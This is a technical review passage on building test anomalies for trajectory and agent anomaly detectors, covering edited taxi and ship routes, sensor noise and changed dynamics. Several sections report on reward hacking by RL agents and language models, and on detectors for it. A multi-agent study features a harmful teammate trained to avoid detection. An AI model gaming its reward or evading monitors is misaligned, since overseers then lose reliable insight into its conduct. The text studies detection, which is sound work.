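For taxis and ships, testers often have position records but no simulator, so editing those records is their only option. *Intention-aware Hierarchical Diffusion Model for Long-term Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Alpcan and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector for long journeys on three kinds of edit. The normal data were Chengdu taxi trips of more than six kilometres and voyages of cargo ships, tankers and tugs in the Bass Strait, between the Australian mainland and Tasmania. The detector divides each journey at *subgoals*, which are destinations and the turning points that many normal journeys share.

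A large detour replaces 60% of a randomly chosen normal journey with a longer path. The parameter d sets the extra distance and is 0.04 for taxis and 1.0 for ships. A small detour uses the same d but replaces 60% of the stretch between two neighbouring subgoals, so the journey still passes through its usual turning points. A route switch uses a short bridge to join the first half of one normal journey to the second half of another. The two halves must be at least a distance σ apart where they split, and σ is 0.03 for taxis and 1.0 for ships.

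The size of these edits is unclear because the paper gives σ in kilometres but gives no unit for d. In kilometres, 0.03 would be a gap of 30 metres, which would barely put two taxis on different streets. If the figures are instead degrees of latitude and longitude, 0.03 is about three kilometres, which would make the switches much easier to notice.

The detector has two parts and raises an alarm if either detects an anomaly. The upper part uses *inverse Q-learning*, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, to estimate how much future reward a normal agent would expect from each possible next subgoal. Suppose normal routes visit subgoals 7, 6, 5, 2, 1 or 7, 8, 9. A trip that visits 7, 8, 5, 2, 1 gets a low value at the move from 8 to 5. The lower part is a *diffusion model*, a neural network that learns to remove noise from data. It adds noise to the part of a trip between two subgoals, reconstructs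 a normal version and measures how much this version differs from the original.

The table gives the F1 in percent for this detector, for each of its parts alone, and for four earlier detectors.

| Detector | Taxi, large detour | Taxi, small detour | Taxi, switch | Ship, large detour | Ship, small detour | Ship, switch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 78.2 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 70.6 | 70.8 | 51.9 |
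| GM-VSAE (probabilistic autoencoder) | 80.1 | 8.2 | 20.8 | 44.3 | 5.3 | 18.3 |
| OIL-AD | 67.7 | 70.1 | 61.2 | 71.9 | 67.2 | 66.1 |
| DeCoRTAD (diffusion-based) | 75.2 | 71.1 | 24.9 | 77.0 | 75.5 | 64.5 |
| Subgoal model alone | 96.6 | 0 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 0 | 89.3 |
| Diffusion model alone | 84.2 | 96.0 | 55.9 | 66.2 | 90.8 | 40.9 |
| Both parts | 95.8 | 93.7 | 91.4 | 91.1 | 89.1 | 83.1 |

Three classic outlier detectors scored below 52% on every test. Among the earlier detectors, GM-VSAE was the best on large taxi detours and the worst on small ones, so a tester who used only large detours would have chosen it. The subgoal model never detects a small detour, because the journey still visits the normal subgoals in a normal order. In all six columns, either the diffusion model or the subgoal model alone beats the combination of the two, presumably because the other model adds false alarms.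 A tester who tried only route switches would reject the diffusion model, and one who tried only small detours would reject the subgoal model. Wang and colleagues tuned every detector for the best F1, so the scores are probably optimistic, but this doesn't explain such large differences between anomaly types.

The main weakness of an edited route is that no agent chose it. A driver who wants a higher fare leaves the short route where a detour will raise the fare and reacts to traffic on the way, whereas an editing program inserts a detour between random points. Because no deviating policy π′ generated the edited route, the log-likelihood ratio between the normal and deviating policies is undefined. Testing on edited routes can show that a detector flags a longer route or an unusual order of turning points, but it doesn't establish whether the detector would flag a dishonest driver.

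Editing can also leave artifacts where two trips are joined. In a route switch, both halves are normal driving, so much of the evidence may lie in the segment that connects them. If that segment crosses a building or requires an impossible speed, a detector that does not model goals can catch it. A simple check is to splice two trips that followed the *same* route, at a point where they pass through the same square, and label the result normal. If a detector raises alarms on these splices, it is reacting to the editing.

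### Less competent agents

If there is a simulator, the tester can record an agent that chooses its own actions. The easiest one to make is a weaker version of the normal agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the ability of trained agents by changing the size of the neural network, the number of training steps, the precision of the actions (by rounding them) and the quality of the observations. Setting any of these low gives a weaker agent. The tester then runs it from the normal starting states and records trajectories in which the environment has responded to every action.

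However, a weak agent differs from the normal one in skill and may have the same goal. A taxi driver who has learned only half the map still tries to take the short route to the station. His mistakes are likely to be spread over the whole trip, like the coin tosses in the 40-step example, so a detector that counts unusual actions should do well. Its success would be good evidence that it can detect incompetence, but not that it can detect a competent driver with another destination.

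A tester can distinguish an agent with a different goal from an unskilled one by scoring each agent under both the normal reward and the reward it supposedly pursues. If the normal goal is to reach the station, an agent that is good at driving to the hotel should score poorly under the normal reward and close to the maximum under a reward for reaching the hotel. An agent that scores poorly under both is unskilled.

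A more capable agent can be a greater concern for an operator than a weaker one. When Pan and colleagues trained agents on flawed rewards, the more capable ones often did more harm.

### Agents trained on another reward

The method that most closely matches the definition of a policy anomaly uses two agents in a simulator, one trained on the normal reward and the other on a changed reward. The tester trains the second agent until it is good at earning the changed reward, then runs both agents from the same starting states. If the new reward has changed the behaviour at all, the second agent competently pursues a different goal.

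It may not have. In *reward hacking*, an agent earns a high reward by the formula used in training but fails to do what the designer wanted. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, a study of this problem, write the average reward of a policy π in an ongoing task as

J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) R(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a, and μ_π(s, a) is the share of its time that the agent spends taking action a in state s (with later steps counting for less). The shares add up to one. Doubling every reward doubles J for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Adding a constant k to every reward adds k to J for every policy, and again the ranking is unchanged. Rewards can also differ only in places that a good agent never visits. Ng and Russell described this ambiguity in 2000, in early work on inverse reinforcement learning.

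In the toy taxi environment, rewards of −2, +40 and −20 therefore lead to the same driving as −1, +20 and −10. Adding a constant can change the driving, because a trip ends at the drop-off. An extra 2 points per step changes the step reward from −1 to +1, so the driver gains reward by prolonging the trip. A tester therefore can't judge from the reward formula alone how different two agents will be, and should compare their action probabilities in the states that the second agent visits. If the divergence D from the previous section is close to zero, the "anomalous" runs are mislabeled normal runs.

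Pan and colleagues made nine flawed rewards, or *proxy rewards*, for simulated traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They compared each with a *true reward* that measured what the designer wanted. In four of the nine cases, the true reward did not fall as agents trained on the proxy became more capable.

In one harmful case, cars merge onto a motorway, and the designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disturbance. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never arrived. In the epidemic case, the proxy reward left out the political cost of restrictions, and a larger network imposed them earlier, before the public could see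 much sign of infection.

### Polynomaly and later tests for reward hacking

Pan and colleagues used the traffic and epidemic simulations to build *Polynomaly*, an early benchmark for detecting policies that have gone wrong. The detector receives a *trusted policy*, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. One author labeled the policies by comparing their true rewards and left out ambiguous ones.

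The baseline detectors run the unknown policy. At every tenth step in traffic, and every step in the epidemic, they compare its action probabilities P with the trusted policy's probabilities Q in the same state. One measure of distance is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*,

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

Another is the *Hellinger distance*, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The anomaly score is either the mean or the range (largest minus smallest) of these distances over the run. The table gives the AUROC.

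| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
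| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Every detector falls below 0.60 on at least one task. In the epidemic, the range did far better than the mean, which may be because the policies disagreed strongly on only a few days. But the samples are tiny. Six problematic and seven acceptable policies form only 42 pairs, so the gap between 0.45 and 0.88 amounts to 18 pairs. F1 is even less informative here. On the task where seven of the ten policies are problematic, flagging all ten gives an F1 of 0.82, and no detector in the table did better.

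Whether Polynomaly tests for a changed intention is also debatable. Within each task, the policies differ in network size and are labeled by outcome, and the trusted policy seems to have learned from the same flawed reward as the others. If so, all of them pursue the same goal, and the problematic ones are those with enough skill to exploit the flaw. Unlike most monitors, the detectors also have access to the unknown policy's action probabilities, so they don't have to infer them from a few trajectories.

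Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a criterion for reward hacking that depends less on one person's judgement. They start from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under this policy, and an agent hacks it if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. They tried this in traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations and with a language model. They focused mainly on prevention, and found that keeping an agent close to the states and actions of the base policy worked better than only keeping its action probabilities close. The same idea might help a detector, because small changes in action probabilities can eventually lead to very different states. Their experiments didn't test detectors, however. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*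 (2026) also uses similar simulations to study prevention.

Fewer recent papers study detection in control agents. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), experts labeled 2,156 training episodes from Atari games, simulated robots, grid worlds and purpose-built environments, and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. A combination of six specialized detectors reached an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for a recurrent autoencoder and 0.67 for Isolation Forest, a general outlier detector. The two most useful of the six compare the proxy reward with the true reward, and removing either lowered the combination's F1 to 0.76. Operators who could measure the true reward during deployment would have much less need for an anomaly detector.

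The paper also has inconsistencies. When it explains how the autoencoder was trained, it describes the 2,156 episodes as free of hacking, and it reports the AUROC of the combination as 0.808 in one place and 0.863 in another. The ranking of the detectors is plausible, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a language model can exploit a rare feature, such as a flattering tone, while barely changing its overall KL divergence from a reference model. The divergence is an average, so a large change in rare situations has little effect on it. Researchers have therefore begun to examine what happens inside the models. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains an auditor on the reward model's internal representations, because honest and exploitative answers can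 both receive a high reward.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an auditing agent to find when hacking began during training. The agent succeeded in three case studies by narrowing the interval between clean and hacked versions of the model. In a fourth, it compared only the first and last versions, which can reveal that a hack exists but gives little indication of when it began. The successful cases mostly involved visible traces, such as repeated words or templates, so they provide little evidence that the agent can date subtler hacks.

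### Two goals that share the first fifteen steps

Even a well-trained agent with a different goal may behave normally for most of a run. Suppose a taxi starts at the western end of a street that runs 15 squares east to a junction, with no side streets. The station is five squares north of the junction, and a hotel is five squares south. Both the normal driver and the other driver get −1 for every step, but the normal driver gets +20 for reaching the station, while the other gets +20 for reaching the hotel.

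Suppose two taxi drivers follow different policies, but driving east is the best action for both on each of the first 15 steps. At step 16, one turns north and the other south. The GPS receivers add a little noise, with the same distribution in both taxis, so the trajectories vary from run to run, but their distributions before the turn are identical. The first 15 steps therefore add nothing to the log-likelihood ratio, and any detector's scores on them have the same distribution for both drivers. Every detector, including one given both exact policies, has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 before the turn, and more training data can't improve this.

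A test can overstate how early a detector catches anomalies if it counts every alarm during the second driver's trip as a success. If false alarms occur independently on 1% of normal steps, as in the earlier example, 14% of either driver's trips will have at least one in the first 15 steps. The detector then appears to have caught 14% of the anomalies before any evidence existed.

The opposite mistake is to label all 20 steps of the trip to the hotel as abnormal. A detector that raises an alarm on each of the last five steps, and never on a normal step, then has a recall of 5/20 = 25% and an F1 of 0.40, even though it could not have done better without guessing. The tester should therefore find where the two policies first differ and count anomalies from there.

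The same applies when a tester switches policies during a run. *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) let a simulated microdrone run normally for 10,000 steps, then introduced an anomaly in either its policy or its reward at each of the next 10,000. The tester therefore knows exactly when the anomaly starts. But if the taxi's driver switches goals on the sixth square of the street, no detector could know of the change until ten steps after the tester does.

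The argument holds only for what the trajectory records. If the hotel driver goes faster on the shared street because the hotel pays for punctuality, and the log includes speed, the two distributions differ from the start. A monitor with access to the driver's booking, or to the internal activity of a neural network, has information that the positions don't contain.

### Replacing a member of a team

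When one agent in a team follows a changed policy, its teammates can serve as detectors. The tester trains the team to cooperate, trains each member to predict its teammates' actions from what it can observe, and then replaces one member's policy with a different one. This produces runs in which all the agents but one follow their normal policies.

In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) replaced a teammate with an agent that had learned to minimize the team's reward. Their detector scored each action by the logarithm of the ratio between its predicted probability and that of the most probable action. Unlike plain action surprise, this score doesn't penalize a teammate for choosing between two equally likely actions. The AUROC was 1.00 in two StarCraft battles and 0.98 in both a chase game and a food-collecting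 game.

*Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025), a later study by the same researchers, covers actions that vary continuously, such as the force of a motor. The detector predicts a mean and a covariance matrix for each teammate's action, then measures the Mahalanobis distance of the actual action from the prediction. It raises an alarm if this distance stays too high or too low for a while, so it can also detect an agent that has become unusually predictable. The study included a replacement that worked against the team and one that acted at random.

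| Game | AUROC, harmful goal | AUROC, random actions | Team reward, normal | Team reward, harmful goal | Team reward, random actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiwalker | 0.996 | 0.995 | −12.7 | −107.6 | −75.6 |
| Tag | 0.993 | 0.843 | 101.8 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| World Comm | 0.995 | 0.677 | 37.6 | 26.7 | 30.4 |
| Pistonball | 0.999 | 0.997 | 228.6 | 83.1 | 202.1 |

In every game, the purposefully harmful player was at least as easy to detect as the random one. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only replacements with very little effect on the team can escape detection, but their results only partly support this. In Tag, the random player reduced the team's reward 91% as much as the harmful one did but was clearly harder to detect. In Pistonball, the random player reduced it only 18% as much and was detected almost perfectly. Detection seems to depend more on how far the new actions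 are from the predicted ones than on how much damage they do.

This construction tests a detector on an extreme case, an agent whose goal directly opposes the team's. In the earlier study's food-collecting game, a replacement that had also learned to avoid detection did as much damage as the openly harmful one, and the detector caught only about 20% of its runs. Kazari and colleagues suggest that teammates may see too little of what the others see, or that the task may require such precise cooperation that a small change of policy ruins it. A tester should also count alarms about the innocent members, since a harmful teammate can push them into situations their training never covered.

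### Unusual but legitimate behaviour

All these methods produce abnormal agents that the detector should catch. A test with only such agents can't distinguish a detector of wrongdoing from one that flags anything unusual, so the test also needs a *negative control*, an agent that behaves unusually for a legitimate reason.

For the taxi, the control could be an honest driver on a day when the usual street is closed. The tester trains an agent on the normal reward in a simulator with the street closed, and the agent learns to take a detour. The matching anomaly is an agent that takes the same detour when the street is open, because the fare is higher. A detector can tell the two apart only if the recorded state includes the closure. The tester should report the alarm rate on the controls separately, because a detector that flags 90% of the dishonest drivers and 85% of the diverted honest ones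 is mostly detecting detours.

Weather is a common reason for ships to leave their usual route. Kim, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *Rarity-Gated Context Conditioning for Offline Imitation Learning-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection*, combined ship positions from the Bass Strait with wave height, wind speed and wind direction. Storms are rare, so a detector has few examples of how ships normally behave in them and may raise too many false alarms. Their method extends OIL-AD with a network that adjusts the detector's internal features to the weather. A gate controls how much of the adjustment to use, based partly on a rarity score calculated from the Mahalanobis distance between the current waves and wind and their average. The gate becomes more decisive in unusual weather.

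Each anomaly was a normal voyage with part of its route moved two degrees east, whatever the weather, after which it rejoined the original route. The test data contained ten normal voyages for each anomaly. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Detector | F1 | False alarms on normal voyages |
|---|---:|---:|
| OIL-AD without weather | 0.524 | 12.0% |
| Weather added as extra inputs | 0.520 | 11.2% |
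| Features adjusted to the weather | 0.577 | 9.8% |
| Adjustment with a gate that ignores rarity | 0.582 | 10.8% |
| Adjustment with the rarity gate | 0.595 | 9.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from adjusting the features to the weather, and the rarity gate adds little. In the 20% of voyages with the rarest weather, the full method had an F1 of 0.547 and a false-alarm rate of 9.2%, compared with 0.604 and 9.8% in ordinary weather. Anomalies were therefore harder to identify in rare weather, but false alarms were no more common.

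This is still only half of the control the problem requires. The normal voyages presumably include some ships that changed course to avoid a storm, but Kim and colleagues don't label them separately, so a low false-alarm rate in storms could come mainly from ships that kept to their usual route. The injected detours are also crude. Two degrees of longitude is about 170 kilometres at this latitude, and moving a stretch of the voyage sideways preserves the ship's course within it, so the abnormal actions are concentrated where the ship leaves its route and returns. The weather record also stays the same even though the ship's position has changed. A stronger test would pair real storm detours with detours of similar size in calm weather.

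An unusual goal is harder to control for than an unusual context. If a taxi company starts serving a new suburb, the first trips there will be unlike any in the training data, and weather reports and lists of closed streets won't explain them. The trips are legitimate because the company has authorized them, but a detector can take this into account only if the record includes the booking. The tester can check whether the detector does so by running the same trip with and without a booking.

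## Adding noise and faults to normal trajectories

A perturbed anomaly takes less work to make than a policy anomaly, because the tester doesn't need a second agent. The normal agent keeps its policy, and the tester disturbs its readings, its actions or the way its surroundings respond. How hard the result is to detect depends on the size of the disturbance, whether it persists or changes at every step, and, if the agent is still running, how the agent reacts to it.

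### Common disturbances

In the table, sₜ is the true state, oₜ is the reading, uₜ is the commanded action, and the disturbance starts at step t₀.

| Disturbance | Formula or procedure | How to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise | oₜ = sₜ + εₜ, with a new random εₜ at every step | Edited record or live run |
| Sensor drift | oₜ = sₜ + δ(t − t₀) | Edited record or live run |
| Correlated noise | oₜ = sₜ + Yₜ, where Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ | Edited record or live run |
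| Random actions | With probability p, a random action replaces uₜ | Live run |
| Altered dynamics | sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + k(s′ₜ₊₁ − sₜ), where s′ₜ₊₁ is the normal next state | Live run |

Each εₜ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Mittag and colleagues made σ proportional to each measurement's usual spread, so that one setting suits both a position that varies widely and a tilt that barely varies. A drift of δ per step shifts the reading by 100δ after 100 steps, but by only δ from one step to the next.

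When actions vary continuously, testers usually add noise to the command. They can produce a fault instead by adding a constant to the command or multiplying it by a constant. A multiplier of 1 leaves the dynamics unchanged, and a multiplier of 2 doubles every movement. Testers can also change a physical constant in the simulator, such as gravity, and the simulator then computes the effects.

### Editing a record or disturbing a live run

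A tester can add noise or faults to a stored trajectory after the run has ended. This is quick, and each disturbed trajectory can be compared with an original that differs only in the disturbance. If the tester adds the disturbance during a live run instead, it affects the actions the agent goes on to choose, so the agent's later states change too.

If a tester changes one action in a finished taxi record from east to south, the next recorded position is still one square to the east, which is impossible in dry weather. A dynamics model will flag that move. If the driver had really turned south, the taxi would have gone south and the model would have had nothing to flag. Mittag and colleagues therefore edit finished records only to disturb the readings, and rerun the simulator to test stuck actuators and altered dynamics.

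Even for sensor noise, the two methods can give different results. Suppose a car measures its distance from the middle of its lane and at every step steers back by half that distance. Without noise, it stays in the middle and never steers. If the tester adds noise with a variance of 1 to the recorded distances, they vary while the recorded steering stays at zero. A detector that scores choices would rate this record as highly anomalous.

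If the same noise enters the sensor of a moving car, the car steers by the false readings, so its choices look normal. But the car does leave the middle of the lane, and its true position has a variance of 1/3. A detector that predicts the next reading from the current reading and the steering has an error variance of 2 whether the noise is added to the record or to the sensor. Editing the record is therefore a fair shortcut for testing that detector, but it makes a detector that checks the car's choices look much better than it would be on the road. An edit is realistic if the noise arises only in the log, for example because a radio link garbles the data sent to the monitor.

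### Eight disturbances that the agent survives

Danesh and Fern built an early benchmark by running trained control agents in seven simulated environments, including a pole balanced on a cart, a moon lander and several walking robots. In each anomalous run, the agent operated normally until a random step, when one of eight disturbances began and continued to the end. The benchmark has 10,000 normal trajectories for each environment and 1,000 anomalous ones for each disturbance.

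Four of the disturbances affect sensors. They add independent noise to a reading, set it to zero, multiply it by a constant, or add noise that slowly grows. The agent acts on the corrupted readings. The other four change the dynamics through wind from the left, wind from the right, stronger or weaker gravity, and altered body parts or engine power. Half of the benchmark is therefore not subject to the objection by Haider and colleagues that this work only added noise to observations.

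Danesh and Fern avoided disturbances that make the agent fail at once. A robot that has fallen over is trivial to detect, and by then an alarm can't prevent the fall. They changed at most 20% of the readings and used pilot runs to choose the sizes of the disturbances. The balancing agent's average reward fell from 500 to between 405 and 448, depending on the disturbance, and the lander's fell from 214 to between 81 and 186.

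Four models that predict future readings from past ones detected sensor disturbances better than changed dynamics. Averaged over the models, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor disturbances, depending on the environment, but only between 0.77 and 0.83 for changed dynamics. The changed dynamics generally reduced the agents' reward more, so the more harmful disturbances were harder to detect.

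Some of the sensor disturbances were also very obvious. In Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum, four of the six readings are sines and cosines, which always lie between −1 and 1. The benchmark's noise for this environment has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. When it affects one of those four readings, about two-thirds or more of the resulting values are impossible, and a simple range check would catch them.

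The false-alarm rates were high, averaging between 9% and 18% of normal steps. For the cart and pole, the detectors took 6.8 steps on average to raise an alarm under changed dynamics, and they raised false alarms on 18% of normal steps. If alarms went off independently at random on 18% of steps, the first would come after 5.6 steps on average. The actual false alarms may come in clusters, but the short delay is still poor evidence that the detectors had detected the change.

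Danesh and Fern also varied how far ahead their main model predicted. One-step predictions usually worked best, but predictions 10 or 20 steps ahead made slow drift easier to detect. If a sensor drifts by δ per step, a prediction based on readings from 20 steps ago is off by 20δ, while a one-step prediction is off by δ.

### Random noise, attacks and images from other games

A tiny disturbance can be easier to detect than a much larger one. Zhang and colleagues, whose detector measures Mahalanobis distance inside the agent's policy network, tested it on three kinds of abnormal image in six Atari games. For random outliers, they added Gaussian noise to the image. For *adversarial* outliers, they looked for a small change η that would make the policy choose its least likely action, a_w:

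minimise −log π(a_w | s + η), subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε.

The third kind consisted of images from other games, which the paper calls out-of-distribution states. Half of the test images were abnormal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 50%. The table gives the percent accuracy for *Breakout*, with a threshold meant to produce false alarms on 5% of normal images.

| Abnormal images | Mahalanobis | Robust version |
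|---|---:|---:|
| Random noise, σ = 0.02 | 51.6 | 63.2 |
| Random noise, σ = 0.04 | 63.3 | 88.5 |
| Adversarial change, ε = 0.001 | 88.3 | 90.8 |
| Adversarial change, ε = 0.01 | 95.3 | 92.6 |
| Images from *Asterix* | 50.4 | 90.6 |
| Images from *Space Invaders* | 50.3 | 89.0 |

The ordinary detector caught most of the smallest adversarial changes but almost none of the images from a different game. This makes sense because it measures activity in the policy network. An attack that reverses the agent's choice has to change that activity, while an image from another game may produce fairly normal activity.

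Accuracy at a single threshold can't explain the robust version's advantage. In the racing game *Enduro*, its accuracy was exactly 95.9% in five of six tests, probably because it caught every anomaly in those five and raised false alarms on 8.2% of normal images, instead of the intended 5%. The ordinary version reached 99.4% on adversarial changes in *Enduro*, so its false-alarm rate there was at most 1.2%. Some of the robust version's success may therefore come from raising alarms more readily. An AUROC would have separated this effect from a real improvement in the scores.

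These tests also evaluate images one at a time, without regard to their order, so they can't show whether a detector would notice an abnormal sequence of individually normal images.

### Noise that persists

Independent noise is a poor model of many real disturbances. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera, which distorts one reading after another in a similar way. They imitate this with *autoregressive* noise, in which each value depends on earlier values:

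Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

With φ = 0, the noise is independent. With φ = 0.9, each value keeps 90% of the last one and adds a new random part. If Y has a variance of 1, the difference between neighbouring values has the variance

Var(Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁) = 1 + 1 − 2φ = 2(1 − φ).

This is 2 for independent noise and 0.2 for φ = 0.9. The readings are equally wrong on average in both cases, but a detector of sudden jumps receives only a tenth of the signal when φ = 0.9.

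The comparison requires both kinds of noise to have the same variance. This is easy to get wrong because the statsmodels library, which Nasvytis and colleagues used to generate their noise, takes the standard deviation of εₜ as its input, not that of Yₜ (josefpktd, *Source code for statsmodels.tsa.arima_process*). With φ = 0.95, the value they use as an illustration, the standard deviation of Yₜ would be 3.2 times that of εₜ unless the tester rescales the noise.

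Tests that change the correlation of existing noise are harder than tests that add noise to a clean run. In these tests, the agent trains and operates with independent noise from the start, at levels that reduce its reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%. At a random step, the noise becomes correlated over time but keeps the same size. Each noise value depends on the previous value in the one-step version and on the value two steps earlier in the two-step version. The noise affects either the agent's readings or the true state just before each transition.

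The simplest test has essentially no agent, and the readings consist only of noise. PEDM, the ensemble that predicts the next state from the current state and action, had an AUROC of 0.51 for one-step noise and 0.50 for two-step noise. We should expect this, because in training the last reading contained no information about the next, so the best prediction was always the average. The prediction error therefore depends only on the size of the noise, which doesn't change. The result also suggests that Nasvytis and colleagues did rescale the noise, because PEDM would have detected the change if the noise had tripled in size.

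PEDM did little better when the noise affected real control tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.59 for noisy readings and 0.57 for noisy states. The main exception was a simulated robot arm with one-step noise in its readings, where the average was 0.84. In that case, the alarm went off after about 20 steps. Because the alarm responds only to high scores, the prediction errors must have grown, even though smaller jumps should have made them fall. Perhaps the persistent false readings led the arm into unfamiliar positions.

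Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so the reported value alone would not have shown whether a detector's scores rise or fall during an anomaly. When independent noise changes to noise with φ = 0.9, a pure jump detector would have a true AUROC of 0.20. This would be reported as 0.80, even though the detector's usual alarm would be less likely to go off during the anomaly than before it.

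### DEXTER

Nasvytis and colleagues designed their own detector, DEXTER, to examine several steps together. It works as follows:

1. It takes the last ten values of one measurement, such as the angle of the pole.
2. It calculates hundreds of statistics from them, including the median, the number of peaks, and the correlation between values one or more steps apart.
3. It passes these statistics to an *isolation forest*, a set of trees that split the data at random. Unusual cases tend to end up alone after only a few splits, so a short path gives a high anomaly score.
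4. It repeats this for every measurement, with a separate forest for each, and averages the scores.

DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.89 on pure one-step noise and 0.83 on pure two-step noise. It was the best of four detectors in 17 of 18 tests with noisy readings and in 11 of 12 with noisy states. Its AUROC ranged from 0.99 for Acrobot with strong one-step noise in its readings to 0.51 for the robot arm with medium one-step noise in its state.

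On simpler disturbances, whether DEXTER or PEDM scored higher depended on the size of the disturbance. Nasvytis and colleagues used five disturbances from Haider and colleagues: scaled actions, noisy actions, a constant offset to the actions, a changed body mass and an added force. For minor versions on the cart and pole, DEXTER scored between 0.72 and 0.76, and PEDM scored lower in four of the five. For severe versions, PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.00, while DEXTER fell to between 0.55 and 0.71. A severe disturbance may topple the pole before a ten-step window contains much evidence of it. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both detectors together.

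### Two statistics instead of 794

*DEEDEE* (2025), by Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, reduces DEXTER's 794 statistics per window to two. One is the mean. (The abstract calls it an episode mean, but the algorithm averages over the same ten-step window as DEXTER.) The other measures how similar the latest value x_w is to the w − 1 values before it:

similarity = c × exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σᵢ (x_w − xᵢ)²

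The constants c and σ control the scale, and this σ is unrelated to the noise. The rest of the detector works like DEXTER. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over noise levels or types of fault. The first five rows are for correlated noise.

| Test | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cart and pole, noisy readings | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
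| Robot arm, noisy readings, one-step | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Robot arm, noisy readings, two-step | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Cart and pole, noisy states | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Robot arm, noisy states | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Robot arm, five minor disturbances | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Robot arm, five severe disturbances | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

DEEDEE matches or beats the heavier methods on most of the correlated noise, but it does far worse than PEDM on severe disturbances of the arm. Aljaafari and colleagues wonder why it can detect correlated noise, since neither statistic measures correlation directly. They also ask whether it distinguishes between different patterns of noise or only detects that noise has appeared.

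Correlated noise cancels less than independent noise when it is averaged. If the noise has a variance of 1, the mean of ten independent values has a variance of 0.10, but with φ = 0.9 it has a variance of 0.73. The sum d also falls, from 18 on average to 7, because the latest value stays closer to the earlier ones. A detector that only measured how far the ten-step mean lies from zero would separate pure noise of this kind from independent noise with an AUROC of 0.77. The test is therefore easy for any detector that averages over a window, even though a good model of single steps fails it.

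The results for the robot arm's other disturbances are more worrying. A detector that responds to a fault should normally do better when the fault is larger, but DEEDEE does not. Its AUROC is 0.72 for both the minor and the severe change in body mass and for both sizes of action offset. It is 0.65 for both sizes of action noise and of added force.

One possible explanation is that the detector partly measures elapsed time. The test treats the steps before the disturbance as normal and the later steps of the same run as abnormal. A robot arm moves toward its target first and may then stay near it, so the window statistics could change even during a normal run. Mittag and colleagues found a detector whose high AUROC came from this kind of change, and they recommend scoring undisturbed runs as if an anomaly had begun partway through. Any AUROC above 0.5 on those runs is an artifact. Aljaafari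 and colleagues don't report such a check, so we can't tell how much of their result is due to this effect.

Simulators can also make tests too easy by being deterministic. If the same action in the same state always has exactly the same result, even slight noise stands out. Chobanov (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed that research had so far concentrated on noise-free environments with deterministic transitions. DEEDEE is fast and a sensible first detector to try, but its success is better evidence that simple statistics are enough for the common tests than that it can detect faults in general.

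### What detecting noise implies about policy anomalies

In all these experiments, the agent keeps its normal policy. A good result therefore shows that a detector can flag interference with a familiar agent. Whether it would also flag an agent with a different goal depends on what the two kinds of anomaly have in common.

Changed policies and random noise can affect a trajectory in similar ways. An unskilled driver who swerves and brakes at random changes the same window statistics as noise does. A lander that hovers instead of landing shifts the average height, which DEEDEE should detect if normal landers seldom hover. Success on noise is therefore a moderately encouraging sign that a detector will catch policy anomalies like these.

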